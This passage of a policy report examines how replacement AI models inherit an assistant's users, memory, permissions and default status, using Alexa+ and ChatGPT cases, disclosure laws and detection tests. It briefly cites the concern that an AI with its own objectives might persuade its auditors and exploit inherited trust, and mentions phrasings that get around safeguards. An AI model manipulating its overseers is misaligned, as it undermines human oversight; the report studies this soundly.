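# Policies to stop an AI assistant's influence passing automatically to new models

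## How a new model takes over an assistant's users, memory and permissions

An AI assistant is a product, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Alexa, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. It runs on a model, the trained program that produces the answers. Providers replace this model often, some of them several times a year, but usually keep the product's name, the app and the user's account. The new model usually also takes over the user's habit of consulting the assistant, the notes on earlier conversations, the access to email or a payment card, and the phone button that opens the assistant. In most cases, nobody outside the company has agreed to this transfer.

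Six kinds of policy could limit the influence a new model inherits. Providers can disclose that a model has changed. They can let customers stay on an older version, or test the new model again before it takes over. Limits on memory reduce what can be passed on, while rules on data portability and on equal access for rival services make it easier for users to leave. Legislators and companies adopted most of these measures to protect consumers, promote competition or make products safer. Treating them as checks on inherited influence is an inference that their makers usually did not draw.

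### The four parts of an influence channel

An *influence channel* is an ongoing way for an assistant to affect what people believe or do. The term covers a person's habit of asking the same assistant every morning, but not a single persuasive answer.

An assistant's channel to its users has four parts. The first is trust and habit. Someone who has asked an assistant about recipes and medicine labels for a year, and has seldom caught a mistake, stops checking its answers. The second is stored memory, which is what the product keeps about the user between conversations. The third is account permissions, which let the assistant read or act in other services, such as a calendar or a shop. The fourth is default placement, which means that the wake word, home button or search box opens only this assistant unless the user changes a setting.

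According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, Alexa draws on a user's notes, calendars, emails, attachments and linked accounts. It bases recommendations on order history, songs played and topics discussed. For example, if a user once mentions liking Thai food, that may shape a later restaurant suggestion. Alexa can also buy things using the customer's default payment and shipping settings.

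The provider keeps the assistant's memory in a database and its permissions in an account record. The device stores the default assistant setting, and users' trust in the assistant is their own. Because all of these are outside the model, they stay in place when the model changes, and the new model can influence users through them.

### What happens when the provider changes the model

When a provider finishes a new model, it saves it as a *snapshot*, a fixed version with an identifier that should always return that version. Most people never see the identifier. They reach the model through an *alias*, a name that stays the same when the provider changes which snapshot it points to. For example, "assistant-latest" might point to the March snapshot on Monday and the September snapshot on Tuesday, and a program that requests "assistant-latest" would keep running with no change to its code.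 Consumer apps work the same way even when they show no technical name, because the user opens the same app and gets whichever model the provider has put behind it.

The provider can therefore complete the *handover*, the passing of an influence channel from one model to its replacement, by changing one entry in its settings. The next message goes to the new snapshot. If the product has a memory, the software attaches the stored notes to that message, so the new model has the user's preferences and history from its first exchange with the user. When the user agreed to the memory, perhaps two models ago, the agreement was with the product rather than with a particular model.

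Permissions pass in much the same way. When someone connects an email account, the email service typically issues a digital key to the assistant's provider. The key belongs to the provider's application, whichever model the application calls, so it stays valid when the model changes. Because the company and key are unchanged, the email service has no reason to ask anything. The default button also still opens the same app. If one company makes the device and another the assistant, their contract might give the device maker a say over the change. Competition law governs access to the button itself, as in the European dispute over Android.

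Trust needs no transfer at all. The user goes on asking.

A handover is *automatic* if nobody outside the provider has to agree to it. By that test, the ordinary consumer upgrade is automatic in all four parts. *Integrators*, organisations that build a model into their own products, are a partial exception. An integrator that calls a snapshot by its identifier has to decide to switch before its customers get the new model. Those customers are usually no better informed than other users.

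### Alexa and Alexa+

Amazon's replacement of Alexa with Alexa+ follows these steps in millions of homes, though more openly than most because Amazon gave the new version its own name. The original Alexa, the voice assistant in Echo speakers, worked from fixed commands. *Why There's Simply No Need For Amazon Alexa Anymore* (BGR) compares it to the dialogue trees of a video game. Amazon announced Alexa+ in early 2025 and opened it to all US customers in 2026. It has an entirely new architecture, with large language models from Amazon's own Nova family and from the AI company Anthropic (Amazon, 2026). So the familiarity a household had built up with Alexa over years passed in part to models from a company it may never have dealt with.

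At first, people had to ask for the upgrade to Alexa+, and tens of millions joined what Amazon called Early Access. Around the turn of 2026, Amazon began upgrading members of Prime, its paid subscription, without waiting for them to ask. Android Authority's *Amazon is forcibly upgrading Prime members to Alexa Plus* (2026) described a change with neither an opt-in nor an opt-out. In a message on the Echo, reproduced in VICE's *Amazon Is Annoying Its User Base With Automatic Alexa+ Updates* (2026), Amazon told users that the free update "won't require any action from you" and that a confirmation email would follow. The message added that, after the update, they could switch back by saying "Alexa, exit Alexa+".

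Despite the notice, many users realised the assistant had changed only when its voice or behaviour felt different, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning*. Thubron's *Amazon Prime members are being auto-upgraded to Alexa+* quotes one person who had refused the upgrade for weeks and woke one morning to find it installed. These complaints come from Reddit, where annoyed people are more likely to post than contented ones, so they are little evidence of how common the experience was. They do show that some customers were upgraded after explicitly refusing.

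Alexa+ kept the old assistant's settings and preferences, as Thurrott's *Amazon Starts Pushing Alexa+ to Prime Members with Echo Devices* noted. It also kept the wake word and ran on the same devices in people's homes. Amazon's *Personalize Alexa's Voice Responses* lists an enhanced version of the original voice for users who want the new system to sound like the old one.

Alexa+ received broader permissions than its predecessor in two respects. Joining Alexa+ turns on Follow Up Mode on compatible Echo devices, which lets people make another request without repeating the wake word. With Alexa+, Amazon may also pass relevant information from a customer's interactions to the developers of "skills", the third-party services that run on Alexa, so that they can personalise what they offer, according to the company's FAQ. In the FAQ's example, a music skill receives information about someone's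 snorkelling plans.

Outside companies' own channels to users fared worse. During Early Access, Amazon kept only some of the original features, chosen by how much people used them. Aiir's *Skills on Alexa+*, a support page for radio stations whose skills Aiir builds, warned that there appeared to be no backwards compatibility once a device had Alexa+. A station could lose its listeners on that device through a decision that neither it nor they took part in.

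Customers can still return to the original Alexa, with qualifications. In May 2026, Amazon's *Cancel Your Alexa+ Subscription* told them to say "End Alexa+" to switch the device back. In November 2026, a German reviewer, Martin Thalberg, reported in mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* that he had gone back after a week. He had used Alexa for years to switch lights and set timers, but when he named a lamp and a brightness, Alexa+ tried to turn up the heating. He was on an Early Access trial that came with a new device, so his account confirms that switching back works in Germany but is not direct evidence about converted Prime members in the United States.

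Reverting to the original Alexa also does not undo everything. Follow Up Mode stays on until the user turns it off separately, and the free Alexa+ chat in the app and the browser cannot be deactivated. Make Tech Easier's *Amazon’s Forcing Alexa Plus On Prime Members* advised readers that the command to revert might take several tries and that they should keep asking if the assistant started promoting the upgrade. A contributor to the AppleVis forum thread *Alexa Plus* (2026) disabled Alexa+ in his Amazon account and found that it came back by itself. Android Authority reported one user's complaint of a flood of advertisements after reverting, and BGR reported that some users suspect Amazon of making the original Alexa worse, which the company has not confirmed. Each of these reports is weak evidence, but the last would be the most serious if true, because users who reverted would get a worse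 assistant than the one they had before.

The handover is still automatic when users can leave with a spoken command, because they can reverse it only after the new models have received their settings and accounts. TechRepublic found that many of the complainants objected to this and wanted to be able to decline the change beforehand. Amazon also updates all the devices registered to an account, and according to Make Tech Easier, one successful exit command reverts them all. One person's choice, or failure to refuse, therefore determines which assistant everyone else in the house gets.

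In August 2026, Amazon extended free access to Alexa+ to owners of eligible Fire TV devices in the United States, with or without Prime, as Engadget's *Amazon's Alexa+ AI assistant is now free* reported. PC-Tablet's *Amazon Makes AI Alexa+ Free for Fire TV Users Without Prime Subscription* described that upgrade as also automatic.

### How far an assistant can move people

All this matters mainly if assistants can change what people think. The strongest evidence that they can is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies risks from advanced AI) and two other universities. It reports four experiments, with plans registered in advance, covering 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

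In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long. The researchers randomly assigned them to talk with either an AI system or a human persuader. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research and stood to win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to the comparison group, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

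The effect also extended to behaviour. In the fourth experiment, participants talked to either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser whose firm had raised money for Save the Children for years. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Relative to the comparison group, the fundraisers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the model by 21.3 pence.

It is less clear how much of this applies to an everyday assistant, because the researchers instructed the models to persuade, which a provider normally does not do. The AI's advantage also came from producing more text. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to messages of human length at human typing speed, it matched but did not beat debaters who had received extra coaching and were among the best in the world. A smart speaker talks at roughly human speed, so this restricted version is probably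 a better guide to Alexa+.

In September 2026, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months.

Hackenburg and colleagues interpret that decay cautiously, concluding that the real-world consequences may depend on how often people converse with AI. A conversation whose effect fades in months matters much less than a default assistant that somebody talks to daily. Amazon reports that customers interact with Alexa+ more than twice as much as with the old Alexa. Extending these two findings to inherited influence is an inference that Hackenburg and colleagues did not test.

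The study also did not test whether trust in one version carries over to the next. Its persuaders and participants were strangers, which the researchers list as a limitation because messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective. A researcher could measure carry-over by taking people who had used an assistant for some months, switching a random half of them to another model without their knowledge, and counting how often each half followed advice they could not check. The Alexa+ reports are a poor substitute for such an experiment, and they are mixed. Most of the customers Amazon describes seem to have kept using the assistant and asked for more. Thalberg stopped trusting it within a week, but over lamps, where mistakes are immediately obvious. A biased news summary or a slightly wrong claim about a medicine would have been much harder for him to notice. In the persuasion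 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that it had lied or made things up.

### The case against automatic handovers, and the case for them

A person who gave a limited assistant access to their calendar and payment settings judged, reasonably, from experience that it could do little harm there. When a more capable model replaces it, the new model inherits that permission and can do far more with it. For example, the original Alexa could reorder paper towels, while Alexa+ can order takeaway food, book a ride or arrange a home repair. Some of those services may require a fresh sign-in, but the user's card and address are already stored, and the user is in the habit of saying yes. The new model therefore has the trust and access that users gave to weaker models, without anyone having decided that it should.

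Hackenburg and colleagues raise two related concerns, though neither is about upgrades. They argue that persuasive AI could shift power to the companies that supply it, even if every user has equal access, because those companies can decide which positions their models will argue for. An automatic handover is one way to exercise that power, because a provider that changes the model changes the adviser of all its users on the same day. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite the concern that an AI system with objectives of its own might use persuasion on the people who audit it. If so, one can infer that a model that inherits its auditors' trust from a well-behaved predecessor starts with an advantage it hasn't earned.

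However, experience with ordinary software supports moving users to new models automatically. Automatic updates exist because most people who have to install updates by hand don't, and they keep running programs with known security flaws. Models have flaws too, such as phrasings that reliably get around their safeguards, and a provider that finds one wants to fix it for everyone. If the provider keeps an old model in service for users who prefer it, it has to defend both models.

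The new model is also often better. A Consumer Reports reviewer who used Alexa+ for months found it a much better assistant than the original, especially for controlling a smart home, though still prone to odd glitches. Thalberg had the opposite experience with the same function, which suggests that many users can be worse off even when a new model is better on average. According to BGR, Google's gradual replacement of Google Assistant with Gemini was widely accepted as a success after early complaints about reliability. A handover might also give users a more truthful adviser, since the models in the persuasion experiments differed widely in accuracy. Some made fewer false claims on average than the human persuaders, while others made far more.

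Finally, few people can judge a model from a dialog box, and users asked to consent to every upgrade will soon click through without reading. Consent of that kind would give the handover legal cover but change little else about it. Some users care a lot about which model they have, as the protests over OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o showed, but they are probably a minority.

The security argument is strong for a repair that otherwise leaves the assistant unchanged. It is much weaker for a change like Alexa+, which was presented as an upgrade but brought new capabilities, suppliers and data flows. Fixing a security flaw doesn't require giving a different assistant to a customer who has been refusing one for weeks. Similarly, the burden of asking for consent is a reason not to ask everyone every time, but a weak reason to override a refusal someone has already made.

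### What to ask of each policy

Any measure that interrupts a handover gives up some of these benefits, so it matters exactly what is lost and whether anyone has to comply. A policy may be *binding* (required by a law or an enforceable contract), *voluntary* (followed by a company that may stop), or only *proposed*.

These policies can cost money for running old models, testing, staff and legal work. They can also make users wait for improvements that already exist, and make the assistant less useful, for example when it no longer remembers a user's preferences. Keeping old models in service or moving data between companies can add security risks. These burdens may fall on the provider, the integrator, the user or the public, and often don't fall on whoever benefits.

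The first case is Amazon's exit command, which the company offers voluntarily. Aiir reports that Amazon says it will continue to support the original Alexa, but gives no end date. The command probably costs Amazon little money for now, because the company has to keep the original running anyway for devices that cannot run Alexa+. But Amazon says 97% of the devices it has ever shipped can run Alexa+, and as the other 3% wear out, the users who reverted will become the only reason to maintain the old system. The command does not delay the upgrade, because users can choose to leave only after it happens. Make Tech Easier reports that the command removes Alexa+ from all of an account's devices at once, so everyone who uses those devices loses its features, not only the person who gives the command. The security risk of running two assistants side by side is hard to judge from outside, and it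 would grow if Amazon gave the older one less attention.

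## Telling users and regulators when the model changes

A disclosure policy requires or encourages the provider to state publicly that the model has changed, the date of the change, and ideally how the assistant now behaves. Amazon gave Alexa+ its own name and put a message about it on the Echo, but most model changes come with neither a new name nor a message.

Announcing a model change can affect trust, because it gives users a reason to check their adviser's answers again for a while. It also makes other measures usable, since customers can hardly refuse or test a new model if they don't know it has arrived. But an announcement doesn't stop memory, permissions or default status from passing to the new model. Lawmakers and researchers working on disclosure have mostly been concerned with catastrophic accidents, deceived consumers and outdated safety tests, not with inherited influence.

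### Where a change can happen

An assistant's behavior can change even if the provider has not released a new model. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) sort the possible changes into three layers.

The model layer consists of the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. A developer changes them by training the model further, by distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one), or by quantization (storing the weights less precisely so that the model costs less to run).

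The system layer is what the provider puts around the weights. It includes the documents and tools the model can use and the system prompt, which contains standing instructions sent to the model with every conversation. It also includes classifiers, which are smaller programs that screen messages for forbidden content, and the routing policy, which determines which of several models answers a given message.

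The surface layer covers differences between the places where people use the model. A company often offers a chatbot app to consumers and an API (application programming interface) to other companies, whose software sends requests to the model directly. The app and the API may use different model versions, system prompts or classifiers. Swapping models partway through a conversation also counts as a surface change.

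Someone whose assistant suddenly stops discussing medicine doses cannot tell whether it has new weights, a new classifier or one new sentence in its system prompt. Although the cause makes little difference to how much that person relies on the assistant, it matters a great deal legally, because existing disclosure rules apply mainly to the weights. Abraham and Bucknall point out that many changes happen in the system layer.

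An update is called *silent* if it changes behaviour and no public disclosure links the change to a named version and an effective date. Even a blog post announcing that an assistant has become friendlier would not be enough unless it also gave the version and the date.

ChatGPT's history shows why the version matters. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and many users complained that it had begun to flatter them excessively. OpenAI reversed the change after a week, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts, but the model was called GPT-4o throughout. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), GPT-4o remained the default for 451 days, but the latest fixed snapshot OpenAI has provided dates from November 2024. Researchers who wanted to study the later versions, which many people had used every day, could not request them by a fixed name.

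### What nine providers disclose

To find out how common such gaps are, Abraham and Bucknall built the Silent Updates Scorecard, a list of 29 questions about what a company tells outsiders when its models change. They applied it to nine companies that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They drew their evidence from public documentation, terms of service and ordinary API access, and recorded it in more than 270 entries, each with a source and a quoted passage.

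The mean score was 16.4 out of 37 points (44.4%). OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8, though Meta kept its API behind a waiting list for part of the study, which limited what the researchers could check. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rated major developers on a broader range of openness measures. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reported that the average score on that index was 40 out of 100, a marked decline from the year before.

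The individual counts are more useful than the totals for understanding handovers.

| What the provider does | Providers |
|---|---|
| Uses model names that carry a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Keeps public release notes or a changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Documents a name that stays fixed to one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Describes changes in the behaviour of existing versions | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| Publishes a list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
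| Flags changes relevant to safety in its release notes | 2 of 9 |
| Includes chatbot updates in the developers' changelog | 1 of 7 |
| Discloses which snapshot is behind its consumer chatbot | 0 of 7 |

The fourth count is uncertain because Abraham and Bucknall write "four of nine" in their text but 3/9 in the code beside it. Either way, fewer than half the providers do it. Their release notes mostly cover launches and prices, which developers need to know to buy the product.

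The Chinese AI company DeepSeek has offered a model through its API since May 2024 under the name "deepseek-chat", which has no version number. Over nineteen months, the company put ten documented releases behind that name, keeping it so that existing programs would continue to work. If another company had built a homework tutor on deepseek-chat in mid-2024, its pupils would have been taught by a succession of different models, even if the company never changed its code.

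DeepSeek recorded these releases in its public notes, so an integrator that read them could have known. The pupils and their parents had no reason to read a changelog written for programmers, and the handovers went ahead on the same schedule for everyone. Disclosure to developers helps users only if the developers act on it, such as by testing the new version or telling users about the change.

People who use a provider's own chatbot are in a worse position. Seven of the nine companies run one alongside their API, and none of the seven discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot is using. Abraham and Bucknall gave no credit for a family name such as "GPT-5", because the company can replace the snapshot while keeping the label. Without the snapshot's date, journalists, researchers and regulators cannot establish whether two users who got different advice were talking to the same model, though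 few consumers would know what to do with the date. Only Mistral includes its chatbot's updates in the changelog for developers.

Safety reports have a similar gap. Seven of the nine providers publish numerical safety results, often in a *system card*, a document that describes a model and its tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 discusses "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but its API offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the card does not state which dated version produced the results. Only Anthropic names a fixed snapshot that developers can call, and Abraham and Bucknall count even that as partial because some reported figures are the highest among several internal versions. A regulator who has read a system card therefore cannot be sure that it describes the model people are using. Outsiders can narrow this gap with tests that detect changes, but these tests do not replace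 a plain statement from the provider.

One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the cited evidence supported each score, which is a weaker check than independent rescoring, so small differences between companies mean little. The zeros are more reliable because, for each question on which every provider scored zero, the researchers searched documentation, archived pages and system card appendices for a counterexample. A zero still means only that outsiders can't see the practice, and a company with a poor score may keep careful records internally.

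### What the law requires

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) imposes the most direct legal duty in the United States to report a new model. It applies to *frontier models*, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one.

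The report must give the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, which roughly means the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. A system card that contains all this information meets the requirement.

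SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". It requires large developers to explain, in a published safety framework, how they decide when a modification is big enough to report. A company could set a high threshold, but it would have to publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days. Smaller frontier developers must file the same basic reports but don't have to publish a framework, so outsiders may never learn what threshold they use.

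New York has adopted almost the same duty in its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The original law did not require a transparency report, but legislators added a requirement modelled on California's (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The published frameworks in New York must likewise address when models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures" (quoted in Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

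New York might eventually define what counts as a substantial modification. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may adopt rules to implement the Act. It is not yet clear whether the office will define the term, or whether it would count a new system prompt.

For handovers, the larger limitation of both laws is that they require a report when a developer releases a model, which may be long before or after the model takes over an assistant's users. Suppose Amazon moved Alexa+ from one Anthropic model to another that Anthropic had released six months earlier. Anthropic would already have published its report, and Amazon would probably not have to report the switch, although millions of households would be getting advice from a different model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY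 Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that the New York law does not cover companies that only use, host or build on models developed by others.

SB 53's disclosure rules probably don't cover changes in the system layer either. The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used in training, including later fine-tuning, which fits a change to the weights much better than a new classifier or routing policy. Developers also don't have to tell users directly, since a report on their website satisfies the law.

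An older California law covers more products, including those well below the frontier threshold, but requires less of developers. According to the legislative summary of SB 53, the older law requires developers to post documentation about their training data before they release a generative AI system or service to Californians, and again before they release a substantial modification. Readers would learn what data went into the system but little about how the assistant's behaviour had changed.

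Some state laws require chatbots to tell users they aren't human. *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*, a survey by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes chatbot rules in about ten states. Maine requires the disclosure if a reasonable consumer might think the chatbot is human. New York requires it from AI companions, systems designed to simulate a continuing relationship, at the start of a conversation, though not more than once a day, and every three hours during the conversation. Washington and Connecticut have similar rules, with hourly reminders for minors. Other rules cover suicide, age-inappropriate content and chatbots that pose as therapists.

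None of the laws in the survey requires notice that the model has changed. The omission is striking in New York's companion law, which defines a companion partly by its retention of information from earlier conversations to personalise later ones. The law covers assistants that build a relationship through memory, yet the company can replace the model that uses this memory without telling the user.

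These statutes would still be a natural place to add such a duty. Many of them bind the company that offers the chatbot to the public, whether or not it developed the model, so they would reach the integrators that SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't cover. Companion apps already need a way to interrupt a conversation with a legally required message, so adding a sentence about a new model would be technically easy.

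### Three triggers for disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague terms such as "substantial modification" with three tests, called triggers, that each lead to a different duty. They present the numerical thresholds as illustrations and leave open which behaviours matter most.

The *capability trigger* applies when a change moves the system's score on a set of benchmarks beyond a threshold, significantly alters what it refuses to do, or gives it a new dangerous ability. The provider would then have to repeat the full safety evaluation. Abraham and Bucknall connect this duty to the EU's AI Act, which has its own rules on re-testing.

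The *drift trigger* detects subtler changes. An evaluator sends the system a large, fixed set of prompts and builds a statistical profile of the answers, then repeats the test later on the model offered under the same name. If the profile has changed by more than a set threshold, the provider must update its documentation. An assistant that has become much more agreeable but no better at mathematics might set off this trigger but not the capability trigger.

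The *component trigger* applies whenever the provider changes a part of the system layer, such as the system prompt, a classifier, the routing policy or the tools the model can use. No test of behaviour is needed. The provider must log the change publicly within a fixed time. This would make public most of the changes that current law does not cover.

Pointing an alias at a new snapshot would probably set off at least the drift trigger. The resulting documentation would help integrators and regulators, but the proposal doesn't give users a message in the app or a right to refuse. Anyone who wanted the proposal to limit inherited influence would have to add both, since it was about whether published safety tests still apply to the deployed system.

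The drift test's main weakness, which Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge, is that a provider can tune its system to the test. If the test prompts are public, a company can keep the answers to them stable while behaviour changes elsewhere. Regulators could rotate the tests or let qualified outsiders use secret ones, but Abraham and Bucknall expect this to reduce the problem without eliminating it.

A series of small changes could also go unreported. If the threshold were five points and four updates each moved the system two points in the same direction, no single update would count, though together they would move it eight points. Comparing each new version with the last one the provider documented, rather than the one immediately before, would prevent this.

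The component trigger is harder to evade by manipulating test scores, because it depends only on whether a part has changed. But outsiders usually cannot see system prompts or classifiers, so they would have to rely on the provider to report changes honestly. Combining the triggers helps somewhat, since an unexplained jump in drift test results would give a regulator grounds to ask which component had changed.

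### Notice when a conversation is rerouted

Routing makes the question of notice more pressing because the model can change within a conversation, sometimes for a single answer. A router can send one message to a fast, cheap model and the next to a slower one, or pass a sensitive message to a model with stricter safeguards. The new model can read what the user told the previous one, and it replies in the same window.

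Some users notice and resent it when a product switches models without telling them. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about model releases, paraphrases a complaint from the time of GPT-5.1 that ChatGPT ignored the user's choice of model and used whichever it liked. The post illustrates how a model menu can mislead people if the product overrides their choice without telling them, though a single post cannot show how often this happened or whether the user was right about the cause.

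Existing disclosure barely covers routing. Abraham and Bucknall did not try to measure it, because none of the nine providers discloses in its API responses which route a request has taken. A routing change would not require a transparency report under SB 53 either, since both models would normally have been released already. The proposed component trigger would record changes in routing policy in a public log, but a person reading an answer would still not know which model had written it.

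Labeling each answer with the model that wrote it would solve most of this problem. A family name would be enough to show that GPT-5 had replied instead of GPT-4o, and anyone who needed the exact snapshot could see it with one tap. The label should appear by default, because people who haven't noticed a switch won't think to ask about it.

One reasonable objection to telling users about a model change concerns safety routing, in which an assistant passes a distressed person to a more careful model. If told about the switch, the person may feel rebuked, or may learn which phrases to avoid to keep the more permissive model. A small label beneath the answer is less likely to feel like a rebuke than a message that interrupts the conversation, but determined users could still learn from the labels what triggers the router.

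### Whether notice changes what people do

The case for disclosure assumes that people rely on an assistant differently once they know it has changed. The most relevant experiment only partly supports this assumption. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied 280 people who trained a simple game-playing agent. The agent moved around a board of squares, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants watched it play and corrected its moves, and the system then chose a new *policy* (the set of rules that determines the agent's moves) to match their corrections.

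After each update, one group only read a notice that the agent had been updated, and the new policy took over automatically. The other three groups watched the old and new policies play side by side and could keep the old one. One of these groups saw the policies play on the board they had just given corrections on, another saw a random board, and the third saw the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

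The choice of board mattered most when an update had made the agent worse across a range of boards. People who saw the most revealing board chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for those who saw the familiar one, which is worse than chance. The second group had watched the agent handle the situation they had just corrected, and many seem to have assumed that it had improved everywhere.

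The group that got only a text notice could not refuse an update, so the experiment has no comparable figure for it. Its members ended up with the weakest agents, which scored 8.11 on average, against 9.77 for the group that saw the revealing board. Part of that gap must come from being able to refuse updates. The random-board group could also refuse them and scored 9.02, which suggests that a well-chosen comparison improves results beyond the effect of being able to refuse.

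At the end, participants chose whether they or the agent would play a round for a bonus. People who had seen the revealing comparisons chose the agent somewhat more often than those who had only read notices, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.078). The study is therefore better evidence about how to present an update than about whether a bare notice makes people cautious. Solomon and colleagues had an objective score for every game, which nobody has for advice about a career or a family quarrel. They also warned participants in advance that updates could make the agent worse, which providers rarely do when they announce a new model.

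A notice such as "we've upgraded your assistant" might even lead users to trust a new model before it has shown that it is reliable. Solomon and colleagues cite research by Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves as evidence that simply telling people a model has been updated can help restore their trust after it has made mistakes, and the same may be true of assistants. The provider usually writes the notice and has every reason to describe the change as an improvement.

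The protests over GPT-4o are evidence from a real assistant, though they are hard to interpret. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, the new model had a different name and a noticeably different manner. Users objected at once, and OpenAI restored access to the old model. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protests and found that 402, about 27%, expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar. Some users treated being able to choose a model as a matter of principle. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected comments in Japanese and English in which users asked to have the earlier model back as an option.

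The users who protested clearly changed their behaviour when they knew the model had changed. But the model's name and manner changed together, so we can't tell from the protests how much of the reaction came from knowing about the change. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports that many users complained that GPT-5 had forgotten their rapport and couldn't follow the private language they had developed with its predecessor. They would probably have noticed these differences without any announcement. The posts also leave out everyone who kept using ChatGPT as before.

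Users can be wrong about what has changed, too. Many described the successors to GPT-4o as cold or robotic, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared successive GPT models by clinical criteria and concluded that empathy was not what had changed. If that result holds up, a notice should describe the differences the provider has measured, because users' impressions may mislead them.

A provider could fairly easily test how telling users about a model change affects their behavior. It would move all its users to a new snapshot, tell a random half of them, and compare how often each half opened the cited sources or asked the assistant to justify an answer. A third group could see old and new answers to the same question that differ in an important way. Until someone runs such a test, the best guess is that a bare notice does little for most people and a concrete comparison does more.

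### Adoption and cost

California requires developers to report the release of a frontier model, and New York will do so from January 2027. Changelogs and alias lists are largely voluntary, and the three triggers are only a proposal. The most useful disclosure for users would be an in-app message that the model has changed, but no law in the Wiley Rein survey requires one.

The reports take little extra work for a company that already publishes system cards, because California accepts those. A report can appear on the day of release, so it need not delay the model. The triggers would be a greater burden. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist them because they would raise compliance costs, expose companies to more audits and remove some of the freedom that silent updates allow. A log entry for a new system prompt might take a few minutes, since a well-run company presumably records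 such changes already. A full re-evaluation can be a lot of work; Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 is more than two hundred pages long. Integrators would also have to read the notices and decide which ones matter to their customers.

Trade secrecy is a reasonable concern for some details. A competitor could learn how a product works from its full system prompt, and an attacker could use a precise description of a new classifier to look for ways around it. SB 53 lets developers redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the original text for five years. This approach seems workable for system changes too. A company can disclose that it replaced a classifier on a certain date without revealing how the classifier works. Secrecy is a much weaker reason to withhold the name of the snapshot behind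 a chatbot, because competitors could do almost nothing with it.

Technical difficulty is also a weak excuse. Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, publishes the numerical precision at which it runs each one. Abraham and Bucknall found that the other six hosting companies they examined do not, although precision can affect a model's answers. They conclude that the difference comes from a choice about documentation.

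Users tire of notices that appear too often. DeepSeek's ten releases in nineteen months would have meant a notice about every two months, which most people could tolerate. Notices for every change to a system prompt or classifier could arrive far more often, and people would learn to dismiss them along with the important ones. Providers could record those smaller changes in a public log for integrators and researchers, and notify users only when a different model replaces the current one or the assistant's behaviour changes markedly.

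## Checking from outside which model is being served

When a program calls a model through an API, the response usually includes the model's name. The provider fills in that name, and Abraham and Bucknall point out that it remains the provider's own assertion even when it includes a date. Changelogs and promises to keep a snapshot unchanged have the same weakness, because an integrator has no direct way to verify them.

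Outsiders can compare a service's answers with answers they already trust, or ask for technical proof of which files the server is running. Both checks can reveal a handover that the provider didn't announce, but neither prevents one. Researchers developed these methods mostly to catch companies that sell a cheap model under an expensive model's name, or to make experiments repeatable, not to watch for inherited influence.

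### Comparing two sets of answers

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so one unfamiliar answer doesn't show that the model has changed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore compares two sets of answers to test whether they could have come from the same model. The reference set can come from a copy of the model that the tester runs, or from the same service at an earlier date. An integrator could save a few hundred answers on the day it approves a model and compare new answers with them every month.

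In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a scrap of Wikipedia text in one of five languages. They collected about 10 answers per prompt from each side and cut them off at 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). To measure how similar two answers to the same prompt are, the test counts the positions at which both have the same token. This count is the *string kernel*, written k. The test then calculates the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD:

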